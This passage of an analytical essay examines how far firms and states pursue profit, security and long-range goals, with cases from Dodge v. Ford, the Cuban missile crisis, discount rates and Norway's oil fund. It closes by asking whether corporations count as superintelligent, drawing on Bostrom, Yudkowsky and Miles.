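Several economists have tried to measure how close firms come to the most profitable choice. In a 2019 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used checkout data from 73 American supermarket, drugstore and general-merchandise chains. Most of the chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, though customers are much more sensitive to price in some neighbourhoods than in others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated this sensitivity store by store and calculated that the median chain was giving up about $16 million of profit a year compared with charging the most profitable prices. But differences in average prices between chains were broadly consistent with profit maximisation.

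In 2023 Avner Strulov-Shlain reported a finer test, on 3,500 products at 25 American chains. Shoppers respond to a one-cent rise from a price such as $4.99 as if it were more than 20 cents. Retailers know this, which is why so many prices end in 99, but they set prices as if the effect were much smaller. He estimated that they lose 1 to 4 per cent of gross profits as a result.

Both results depend on the economists' estimates of how customers would respond to prices the shops never charged. A chain may also have reasons for uniform prices that the estimates miss, such as its reputation for fairness. If the estimates are roughly right, these retailers pursue profit with some slack and a few persistent errors, which is closer to maximising than one might expect from Cyert and March's account.

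Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found a much bigger gap in an experiment published in 2013. They gave randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms free management consulting, mostly basic advice such as recording defects, maintaining the looms and tracking stock, and compared them with control plants. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. The owners' families largely ran these firms themselves, so the split between owners and managers can't explain the lost profit. The owners seem to have neglected the practices mainly because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable. Competition had not driven out the badly run firms, partly because good firms could grow only as far as the supply of managers within the family allowed, which is the sort of obstacle Winter had in mind.

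All three studies cover decisions where an outsider can estimate the right answer. Nobody can do that for a merger or a bet on a new technology, so the studies provide little evidence about how well firms pursue profit in their largest decisions.

### What directors owe to shareholders

Many people believe that the law requires companies to maximise profit. If it did, profit would formally be the company's own goal, whatever its managers felt. They usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company was very profitable. He wanted to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, build a large new plant and employ more people, and he said openly that the shareholders had made enough. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company and were building cars of their own, sued.

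In Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that profit but may not replace it with another goal. It ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, but refused to stop Henry Ford from building a new plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

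That refusal reflects what lawyers call the *business judgment rule*. As Kuipers explains it, courts presume that directors act in the company's best interests, and anyone who says otherwise has to prove it. A director can raise wages, give to the local hospital or keep an unprofitable shop open, and has a good defence if he can say it will pay in the long run. Ford could probably have defended cheap cars as a way to win the market, but he lost the argument about dividends largely because he had described the policy as a kindness.

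The courts have been stricter about sales of companies. Kuipers describes two decisions from Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. In *Unocal* (1985) the court allowed a board to fight off a hostile bid if the bid threatened the company and the response was reasonable, and let the board consider creditors, customers, employees and the community. In *Revlon* (1986) it held that once a sale is inevitable the board must get the highest price for the shareholders. In 2010 a lower Delaware court found that Craigslist's founders had failed in their duty to eBay, a minority shareholder, by adopting defences meant to protect the company's culture. The court reasoned that because they had chosen to make Craigslist a for-profit corporation, they had to accept the duties that came with it.

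Legal scholars disagree about whether the law requires directors to put shareholders first. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2015 that Delaware directors must treat shareholders' welfare as their only end and may consider everyone else only as a means to it. Lynn Stout thought law schools should stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford* as the rule, because the court did not need its remarks on corporate purpose to decide a dispute between a controlling shareholder and a minority. Kuipers concludes that a company may lawfully consider people other than shareholders if it can justify this by long-term value to shareholders. British law is broadly similar. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, while having regard to employees, suppliers, the community and the environment.

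Whichever side is right, the law mostly governs the reasons directors may give for their decisions. Courts rarely examine whether directors chose the most profitable course, and a shareholder would have little hope of suing a supermarket for charging the same price in every town. The law still has some effect on what companies do, because people who must always defend decisions in terms of shareholder value tend to drop proposals they cannot defend that way.

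The Ford case also brings out a goal that the phrase "shareholder value" hides. Kuipers suggests that the phrase really refers to the corporation's assets, and so its power, and that the corporation needs to persuade shareholders to leave their wealth in it. His example of shareholders selling in large numbers is not quite right, because selling shares to another investor takes nothing out of the company. Dividends do take money out, and the Dodges and Ford were fighting over dividends. The word "profit" can refer either to the cash an owner wants or to the growth a company wants.

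### Three explanations of one blockade

States have no shareholders, and no court can order them to seek security, so the claim that they pursue it has to be judged by how well it explains what they do. The best-known test concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1969) explains the choice of a blockade in three ways.

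Model I treats the country as a single rational agent. Writing as a typical analyst would, Allison goes through the six options that Kennedy's advisers considered. Doing nothing would have made every American promise worthless. Diplomacy would have given the Soviet Union time to finish the missiles. Approaching Fidel Castro would have been useless, because Soviet troops controlled the sites. An invasion would have set American soldiers against 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike might have missed some missiles, would have killed Russians, and would have been a surprise attack like the one Americans remembered at Pearl Harbor. On this account, the United States chose the blockade because it was firm without being rash and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in waters where the US navy was stronger.

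Model II treats the government as a loose alliance of organisations that follow their own routines. On this account, the way US manuals classified the Soviet missiles contributed a good deal to the choice of a blockade. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The air force worked from an existing plan for a general attack on Cuba, and proposed bombing the missile sites, the airports, the storage depots and the artillery opposite the American naval base. The manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so the planners assumed that they might move before the bombs fell. The scale of the proposal bewildered Kennedy's advisers, and they dropped the idea of a surgical strike. In the second week someone looked more closely and found that moving a missile took six days. The surgical strike became an option again, but by then the blockade was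 in place.

Routine also determined when the crisis began. On 4 October officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba. The flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October because the air force and the CIA spent much of those ten days arguing over whose pilot should fly it. They eventually trained air force pilots to fly the CIA's planes.

Model III treats the decision as the result of bargaining among particular people with different jobs, loyalties and reputations. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such weapons in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away, so he could hardly do nothing. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first doubted that the missiles made much military difference, but then argued for the blockade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared an air strike to Pearl Harbor. The strike's main supporters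 included the military chiefs and the head of the CIA, whose predecessors had led the president into the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. Allison argues that the blockade was chosen partly because of who supported it.

Another piece of Allison's evidence for Model II should not carry much weight. Kennedy ordered the navy to draw the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from the place and time of one ship's boarding that the navy had never moved its line, but he admitted that what happened was not entirely clear.

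### What the three explanations settle

In 1962 the United States wanted the missiles out of Cuba, its allies reassured and Berlin safe, but having several goals is no sign of disunity, provided that it traded them off consistently. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, think that readers who conclude that the United States was not one agent have been misled by a weak version of Model I, Allison's model of the state as a rational actor. Allison's rational state seems to have one goal at a time, but rational choice theory allows an agent to have several.

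They add that a perfectly unified state can look erratic. In a small game of theirs, the United States chooses whether to inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. The American scores are:

| | Missiles installed | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Close inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

The Soviet Union prefers to install missiles if the inspection is casual and to hold back if it is close. Whichever pair of choices the two sides make, one of them would do better by switching, so the only stable solution is for both to choose at random. With these scores, the Soviet Union should install missiles with a probability of 0.6, because casual and close inspections are then each worth 0.2 to the Americans, who gain nothing by favouring either. Someone who watched the Soviet Union install missiles one year and hold back the next might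 blame rival factions in Moscow, but a single rational decision-maker could have done the same.

Model I also has the opposite weakness of fitting too easily, because a purpose picked after the event can suit almost any history, as a freely chosen utility function can. Allison's sample account explains why the United States could not offer to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey in exchange, on the grounds that the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions. Decades later it became widely known that Robert Kennedy had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that those missiles would go, so the account had given a good reason for withholding a concession that was in fact made.

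The claim that states seek security has the same problem. Each of the six options could be defended as serving American security, even doing nothing, if overreaction was seen as the real danger. The claim helps to explain why the missiles alarmed Washington, but not why it chose the blockade. Explaining that choice requires knowing what the air force had in its files and whom the president trusted.

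Predictions are a fairer test than explanations after the fact, and Allison has a better example of one. In the 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would build a large bomber force, and later a large force of intercontinental missiles, as a single strategist racing the United States might have done. Both predictions failed. Allison points out that the air force was weak within the Soviet military, and that the army's ground forces controlled the missiles until 1960. The ground forces were concerned with war in Europe, and the Soviet Union acquired enough medium-range missiles to destroy its European targets three times over while its long-range force grew slowly. Allison worked this out afterwards, so the case counts against Model I more than it supports Model II. Still, analysts in 1955 might have predicted better if they had considered which part of the Soviet military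 would control the missiles.

Competition does less to correct such errors among states than among firms. Thousands of companies close every year, but few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945, so a state can survive even if its government misjudges its security for decades. Military strength does not guarantee survival either. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads and faced no invasion.

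## How far the goals of firms and states reach

Even if a company pursues profit, with some slack and a few persistent errors, it doesn't necessarily look far ahead. It could operate for 300 years while trying only to maximize the current year's profit.

The claim that firms and states have far-reaching goals is only about how far their goals extend. This is easy to confuse with how long an organisation lasts or how long its actions have effects.

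| Organisation | Lifespan | How long its effects last | Goal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-mining companies in 1850s California | Mostly a few years | Over 150 years so far: mercury they used still washes into San Francisco Bay | A few seasons |
| West Germany's Parliamentary Council | Nine months, 1948–49 | Its constitution is still in force | No end date |
| Bank of England, in setting interest rates | Since 1694 | A few years for each change | Two or three years |

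None of the mining companies aimed to pollute a bay in the twenty-first century. But the Parliamentary Council, which drafted the constitution, aimed to shape the distant future when it barred all later parliaments from amending certain principles, including the protection of human dignity.

The Bank of England has to keep inflation at 2 per cent a year. A change in interest rates can take about two years to have its full effect, so the Bank acts on forecasts two or three years ahead. It may still be doing this in 2300 without looking any further ahead. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* treats simple self-correcting circuits, such as thermostats, as the most basic pursuers of goals, and a thermostat could likewise run for a century while aiming only at the room's current temperature. Runciman points out that the Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years and that Rome lasted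 longer than any present state, but how long an institution lasts doesn't show how far ahead its goals reach.

### Correcting a failure that hasn't happened yet

For Pettit, a goal is a condition that an agent acts to bring about when it finds the condition unmet, as his robot sets a fallen bottle upright. An inflation target easily fits this definition, because new figures come out every month. A goal for 2050 fits less easily, since nobody can observe the failure until it is too late to correct it. A group can have such a goal, in Pettit's sense, only if it responds to forecasts of failure or to missed interim targets.

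Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a target for greenhouse gas emissions in 2050, which was changed to net zero in 2019. The government must also set limits for five-year periods, about twelve years in advance, and publish plans for meeting them. In 2022 the High Court found the government's plan unlawful, partly because officials had not told the minister that the policies whose effects had been quantified would deliver only about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for 2033–37. A predicted shortfall more than ten years away thus helped force the government to write a new plan.

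BP, by contrast, promised in 2020 to cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030, then lowered the figure to 25 per cent in 2023. In 2025 it dropped the target and increased its spending on oil and gas. BP changed the promise when it conflicted with returns to shareholders. On Pettit's test, the returns were a goal of BP's and the cut was at most a provisional plan. Long-term corporate visions probably often fail in this way, though one can tell only when keeping them becomes expensive.

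### Ticks, dogs and tadpoles

The best-known way of comparing the reach of very different agents comes from biology. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines an agent's *cognitive light cone* as the most distant events, in time and space, that it can measure and tries to regulate. In physics, an event's light cone contains everything it could affect or be affected by, given that nothing travels faster than light. A tick's cognitive light cone covers little more than its immediate surroundings and the present moment. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People often plan decades ahead, and sometimes for the whole planet.

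Levin developed the idea partly to explain how cells build bodies. When experimenters displaced a tadpole's eyes and jaws, the organs moved by unusual routes until they formed a largely normal frog face, and then stopped. No single cell has a goal the size of a face. Cells also maintain organs for decades, although many of them live much shorter lives, so that time horizon belongs to the collective. Levin's account of cancer is that when a cell loses electrical contact with its neighbours, its cone shrinks to the size of one cell, and it may then multiply until it kills the body and itself. In his view such a cell serves a smaller self than before but is no more selfish.

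The parallel with organisations is tempting, since a railway can pursue a forty-year plan even if its whole staff leaves within twenty. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) counts corporations among possible agents and profit among possible goals. It describes the cone as the region of space and time in which conditions can motivate corrective action. This is close to Pettit's test, with the addition of how far away those conditions can be. *Cognitive Glues Are Shared Models of Relative Scarcities* (Lyons and Levin) goes further and treats the economy as a collective intelligence bound together by the price system. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of someone who buys a new loaf because hers has gone mouldy. The price of bread rises slightly, and other buyers respond as if the problem were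 their own.

A company's cone is much harder to measure than to draw. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* reports a simulation in which researchers could calculate the farthest distance that each cell used as a setpoint, the target state towards which it corrects. The cones initially grew when cells shared stress signals. Nobody can look up a company's setpoints in this way. The reach of its sensors is a poor guide, since a shipping line may track storms across the Pacific without trying to change them, and the reach of its effects is no better. Lyons and colleagues stress that the cone measures the scale of an agent's setpoints, not how far its sensors or effectors extend. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* accordingly draws two cones, one for the physical states in which an agent could find itself and one for what it cares about.

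Levin and Resnik think the way to detect agency is to disturb a system and see what it does, and they accept that the results are fallible and depend on the observer. To find the far edge of a group's cone, a researcher would have to threaten a distant outcome while leaving the near future alone. A new forecast occasionally does this. In 2008 a Dutch state commission advised preparing for the sea to rise by 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100. A law that took effect in 2012 provided for a fund of about €1 billion a year for flood protection and fresh water, though the sea had hardly changed in the meantime. The memory of the 1953 flood, which killed more than 1,800 people, must have helped, but the amounts reflected a forecast for the end of the century. A property company that sold its seafront plots because of the same forecast would have shown goals that reached only as far as the sale.

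It is unclear even what to measure in an economy. Lyons and colleagues concede that an economy does not regulate itself towards a single form, because its setpoints change with supply and demand. They propose to treat it as a system that keeps updating its own setpoints. A researcher who sees it move away from some state then can't easily tell whether it has missed a goal or adopted a new one, which is another reason to doubt that a market is an agent.

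There is also no obvious way to decide whether a retailer with a one-year plan for ninety countries has a larger cone than a village council with a fifty-year plan for one wood, because the two cones have different shapes. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls the picture with one axis for time and one for space a useful approximation to something with more dimensions.

The same work gives the example of an individual, with no organisation, working to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. *Bioelectric networks* makes the similar point that people can pursue planetary goals whose endpoint may come long after they die, and Levin mentions people who are troubled by the eventual fate of the sun. An individual's goals can therefore reach further than almost any company's, so the claim that groups' goals reach further than individuals' is false if it is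 about the furthest that each can aim. But a person who cares about food prices in 2090 won't be there to notice that they are unstable and correct them, so she needs an arrangement that will keep doing this after her death.

### How a goal outlives its authors

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions to lend the money at 5 per cent to young married tradesmen and let it grow for 200 years. He calculated that each £1,000 would become £131,000 after a century (1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰), when the cities could spend most of it on public works and let the rest grow again. When suitable borrowers became scarce, the managers moved the money into other investments, and in 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Franklin set the 200-year goal himself, and the cities supplied successive people to pursue it.

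They could do this because a city corporation has *perpetual succession*, meaning that it remains the same legal person while its members come and go. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone compared it to the Thames, which is still the same river although its water changes every instant. When a member dies, the corporation keeps its land, debts and contracts, and nobody has to inherit or renegotiate them. Perpetual succession carries assets and obligations forward, but a corporation's goal has to come from something else.

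A company's charter can limit the purposes it pursues, and British courts used to enforce those limits strictly. In 1875 the House of Lords held that a company set up to make railway carriages could not validly contract to build a railway in Belgium, even if every shareholder approved. Companies responded by listing every purpose they could think of, and under the Companies Act 2006 a company's purposes are unrestricted unless its own articles restrict them. A modern business charter therefore does little to keep a company in its founders' line of business, though a charity's stated purposes still bind its trustees.

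Constitutions protect a goal by increasing the number of people who must agree to change it. An amendment to the American constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block it. Offices protect a goal by attaching a duty to a post. A new governor of the Bank of England takes over the inflation target and the staff who produce the forecasts, whatever their earlier views on inflation.

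Endowments pay for a goal without anyone having to persuade each new generation to fund it. The people in charge can still spend the money early, so many endowments have a *spending rule* that limits how much they may take out each year. The economist James Tobin described the trustees of an endowed university as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". English law limits a private trust to 125 years but allows a charity to last for ever, so a private person who wants to fund a goal for longer than that mostly has to do so through an organisation.

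### Norway's oil money

Norway found a large oil field in the North Sea in 1969. Its parliament set up a fund for the oil revenue in 1990, and the finance ministry made the first deposit in 1996. The official aims are to help pay for future pensions and to share the benefit of the oil with generations living after it runs out. All of the state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, now called the Government Pension Fund Global. Part of the central bank manages the fund and invests all of it abroad to avoid overheating the Norwegian economy. Money can leave only through transfers to the state budget, which parliament votes on. By 2025 the fund held around 20 trillion kroner, or roughly 3.5 million for every person in the country.

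In 2001 the government adopted a rule that, over time, the budget should use no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government put at 4 per cent a year. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its real value indefinitely and each generation can spend about the same amount. If the true return is 3 per cent and the government spends 4, the fund shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, and about 60 per cent of it is left after fifty years.

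Norway's 2017 revision of its spending rule suggests that the government was planning decades ahead, although a sceptic could say that the rule only compares each year's planned withdrawal from the oil fund with a permitted percentage. The government lowered that percentage to 3 because it expected lower returns in future, and the old rule would have failed to preserve the fund over the coming decades. Spending was already at about 3 per cent, and the budget was under no immediate strain. The finance minister was Siv Jensen, whose Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money. In 2020 the government withdrew well over 3 per cent to pay for its response to the pandemic, and within a few years spending was below 3 per cent again.

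None of this is guaranteed, because the percentage is a political guideline that a simple majority in parliament could abandon. The Pacific island state of Nauru also had a trust fund, meant to support its people when its phosphate ran out. The fund held more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990, but within fifteen years borrowing, corruption and bad investments had consumed most of it. One of those investments was a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed after a few weeks. Nauru's fund had much the same goal as Norway's on paper, but nobody who saw the money disappearing had both the power and the will to stop it. Norway publishes its fund's holdings and debates its spending every year, so a failure becomes visible while there is still time to correct it.

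### Fifty years at 8 per cent

Many organisations weigh future benefits using a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year of waiting. At a rate *r*, a benefit *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ, so a benefit fifty years away keeps about 2 per cent of its weight at a rate of 8 per cent, and about 18 per cent at a rate of 3.5 per cent.

| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
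|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 3.5% | 71% | 18% | 3.2% |
| 8% | 46% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 12.2% | 32% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for appraising public projects, and it kept that rate in the 2022 edition of its guidance, the *Green Book*. The rate falls to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75, which raises the weight of an outcome fifty years away to about 20 per cent, and to 2.5 per cent for the following fifty years. The highest rate in the table is the average *hurdle rate*, the minimum return a company requires from a project, in a survey of large American firms that James Poterba and Lawrence Summers published in 1995. More recently, Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber used what managers tell investors and found that companies still require returns well above their cost of capital. A company that uses an 8 per cent rate is therefore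 fairly patient by business standards.

Kuipers suggests that a long-lived corporation with a lot of coastal property could easily justify large investments in solving climate change. The arithmetic makes this doubtful. Suppose the company expects to lose $100 million of property to the sea in fifty years. At 8 per cent, preventing the loss is worth $2.1 million today, and at 12.2 per cent it is worth about $300,000. At 3.5 per cent it is worth $18 million. A sea wall that costs $10 million would pass the government's test and fail the company's by a wide margin. (The British rate is net of inflation. If the company's 8 per cent includes 2 per cent inflation, the wall is worth $5.7 million to it, which is still too little.)

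The company may care about the distant future and still refuse to build the wall. If it can earn 8 per cent elsewhere, $10 million invested today becomes $469 million in fifty years, far more than the wall would save. Even somebody who cared only about the company's wealth in fifty years would refuse to build it. A high discount rate can reflect good alternatives as well as impatience. But this defence works only if the $10 million stays invested for fifty years. If the company pays it out as a dividend next spring, nobody at the company is pursuing an outcome fifty years away. The defence also assumes that money can make up for the loss, which is more plausible for a warehouse than for a town.

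The Treasury builds its 3.5 per cent discount rate from 0.5 points for impatience, 1 point for the risk of an upheaval that wipes out the benefits, and 2 points because it expects people in future to be richer and so to gain less from an extra pound. If the rate were only the 0.5 per cent for impatience, an outcome fifty years away would keep 78 per cent of its weight. So a discount rate measures how readily an organisation will give something up now for a later gain, and only part of it reflects how much the organisation cares about people in the future.

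Other pressures further limit how far ahead companies' goals extend. In a 2005 survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, most financial executives said they would avoid starting a profitable project if it meant missing that quarter's earnings forecast. About half of listed American companies disappear within roughly ten years, mostly through mergers.

### When the leaders change

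A goal that reaches far at first may not always do so. Kuipers is fairly optimistic about this because he thinks a corporation's checks and balances do a good job of stopping even its most powerful members from substantially changing its priorities, as when Apple fired Jobs. The Ford ruling supports him as far as the law is concerned.

Profit is the easiest goal for a company to keep, since shareholders, lenders and competitors all punish neglect of it. More specific goals seem to depend a good deal on who is in charge. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed several hundred top managers who moved between large American companies, and reported in 2003 that they took their habits with them, such as a taste for acquisitions or for debt. When Steve Jobs returned to Apple in 1997, he cancelled most of its products within a year or so, including the Newton hand-held computer, but the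 company still sought profit.

New leaders can also change how far a government looks ahead. In 2003 the American budget office told federal agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent when weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. At those rates, a benefit fifty years away gets 23 or 3 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today. Under President Biden the office replaced them with a 2 per cent rate in 2023, which raised the weight to 37 per cent. Within fifteen months, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, though no new evidence about the future justified the reversal.

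Long-range goals are the most exposed to changes of leadership, because more changes come before the outcome. Suppose that leaders change every five years and that each new group has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a given goal. A goal five years away has to survive one change, but a goal fifty years away has to survive ten, and its chance of doing so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That is like adding about 2 percentage points to the annual discount rate. If the chance of keeping the goal at each change rises to 99 per cent, the fifty-year goal has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so it matters a great deal how hard a goal is to change. Engineers can copy software exactly, but the members of a new board each interpret an inherited goal for themselves.

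New leaders do not explain every change. At BP, Bernard Looney, the chief executive who announced the 40 per cent cut, was also the first to weaken it. A target can also change without the goal drifting. Norway's lower percentage was a new way of pursuing the same goal, but an observer who looked only at the percentage would have thought that the goal had changed.

An organisation can also outlast a goal it has achieved. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes to fight polio, and it paid for much of the research behind the vaccine that succeeded in 1955. Pettit's robot stops when the bottle is upright, but the charity, which had offices, staff and a nationwide network of volunteers, turned to preventing birth defects in 1958.

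## What groups do better than any individual, and what they do not

An organisation can have a goal fifty years away and be bad at achieving it. Large firms and states are richer and stronger than any individual, but it is less clear whether they are also more intelligent. Most people who discuss this question use terms from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Three kinds of superintelligence

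Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind does, but much faster. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that no chimpanzee can. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as also having an overall performance, across many very general domains, that far exceeds that of any current cognitive system.

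No firm has speed superintelligence. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. Extra people speed up only the parts of a job that can be done at the same time. If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, ten people finish about 5 times as fast as one person, a hundred people finish about 9 times as fast, and no number of people can finish 10 times as fast.

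Companies are often slower to react than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as anyone could, but the company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it decided how to staff its shops.

Groups also seem unable to achieve quality superintelligence. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity, though nobody can test this. A company could try to hire Einstein, but the ability would still belong to him and not to the group.

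Firms and states come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom's definition excludes them. It requires a system to outperform every current cognitive system, including current firms and states. Bostrom ties this threshold to the early twenty-first century. He adds that present-day humanity might count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

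By definition, no existing company is a collective superintelligence, but we learn very little from this. A company could be enormously more intelligent than a person and still not qualify, because it isn't enormously more intelligent than other companies. To find out how it compares with a person, we have to look at particular tasks.

### Airliners, weights and Go

In the Arbital entry on corporations and superintelligences, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that corporations far outperform any individual on cognitive work that many people can do in parallel. On other work, he puts them somewhere between below average and about as good as the best humans.

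His example of parallel work is designing an airliner. Boeing can design a far better one than any of its engineers could alone. One team can work on the wing and another on the cabin, as long as they agree where the wing meets the body and how much each part may weigh. Nobody has to understand the whole aircraft in detail.

Groups can combine more knowledge than any individual has, but they often fail to bring the relevant facts together. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Engineers made the system much more powerful during testing, but the safety analysis sent to the regulator still described the weaker version. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Many people at Boeing could have understood the danger, but the relevant facts were scattered.

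Choosing a move in the board game Go doesn't divide up this way, because a stone in one corner can affect the value of a move in another. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best players. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much better than that player, and the world champion would win.

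One reason groups don't outperform individuals at some tasks is that communication takes time. Among 10 people there are 45 pairs who might need to exchange ideas, and among 1,000 people there are 499,500. Organisations deal with this by having people pass summaries upwards. A summary can easily include the weight of a wing, but a summary of a Go position leaves out the details that decide the game.

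Estimation is a third sort of task, and groups are good at it. Suppose 25 people guess the weight of a crate, and each guess is typically wrong by 10 kilograms. If the errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by only 10/√25 = 2 kilograms. But if everybody also guesses 3 kilograms too high because the crate looks heavy, averaging doesn't remove that error, however many people take part.

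Averaging estimates also works in machine learning. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that teams combining several models won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. But you can't average strategies the way you can average estimates. If half of a board wants to expand into China and the other half wants to pay off the company's debts, doing half of each may be worse than doing either.

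### Fifty thousand players against one

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played an online game hosted by Microsoft against the World Team, which had more than 50,000 members from over 75 countries. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. The team's advisers, four players aged 14 to 19, then had 12 hours to write recommendations, and its members had 18 hours to discuss them and vote on a reply. The members also had computers and an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

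Yudkowsky uses Kasparov's game against the World Team as evidence that adding people doesn't improve strategy much. That seems right but incomplete, because the World Team did surprisingly well. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The difference seems to have been organisation. One of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of possible continuations, and people on the forum added suggestions and refutations to it. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The first of these was a queen move she had found that nobody had ever played in a recorded game, and it left the position wide open.

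In the ending, the voters failed to recognise the right move when they were offered it. Computer analysis has since proved that the World Team could still have drawn the game on its 54th move. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have held the draw. Krush recommended a different one, the voters chose it, and Kasparov then had a forced win.

Kasparov's game against 50,000 people is only one game, and he sometimes consulted two other players, so it can't establish much. It fits the view that a well-organised crowd can play far better than its typical member and roughly as well as the best individual alive. It doesn't suggest that a crowd's skill grows in proportion to its size.

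### The best of a thousand ideas

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to explain why adding people improves strategy so little. In it, everyone in a company suggests a plan, and the company adopts the best one. The quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them score between 80 and 120.

If *n* people each suggest a plan independently, the best plan scores 100 + 20*m* on average, where *m* is the expected largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. This number rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *n*, which is very slow. It is 1.54 for 10 people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. (Miles reports smaller gains, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which fit a standard deviation of about 10 better than the 20 he states.)

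Miles considers even this too generous to companies, because people in the same company tend to have similar ideas and because somebody has to recognise the best one. If half of the variation in quality is common to everyone, the gain falls to √0.5, or about 71%, of its original size. If the ratings of the manager who chooses have a correlation of 0.5 with the plans' true quality, the gain halves.

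| People suggesting a plan | Best plan, independent ideas | Half the variation is shared | Independent ideas, but an imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 149 |

A company with a hundred people and an imperfect judge would gain about 7 points by hiring nine hundred more people. It would gain about 10 by instead finding a judge whose ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with quality. This may be why companies pay so much for a few people at the top, although the model doesn't show that those people judge better.

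In the model, a person working alone would produce a plan worth 165 about once in 1,700 attempts. A thousand-person company with a perfect judge of plans gets one that good on average, which is superhuman reliability, but every plan is still thought of by one person.

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The program's model of human play estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. A company with tens of thousands of strong players might well have had someone who suggested it, but Miles thinks the people in charge would have rejected it.

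The limit is less strict where a company can test ideas instead of judging them. A drug company can screen a hundred thousand compounds without anyone guessing which one works. But testing a rocket may end in an explosion, as Miles says, and the only way to test a merger is to go through with it.

### Two tests that companies fail

Yudkowsky also proposes two tests that don't depend on a particular task. An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't reliably find errors in its estimates. It is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can't find a better plan for reaching its goals than the one it is following.

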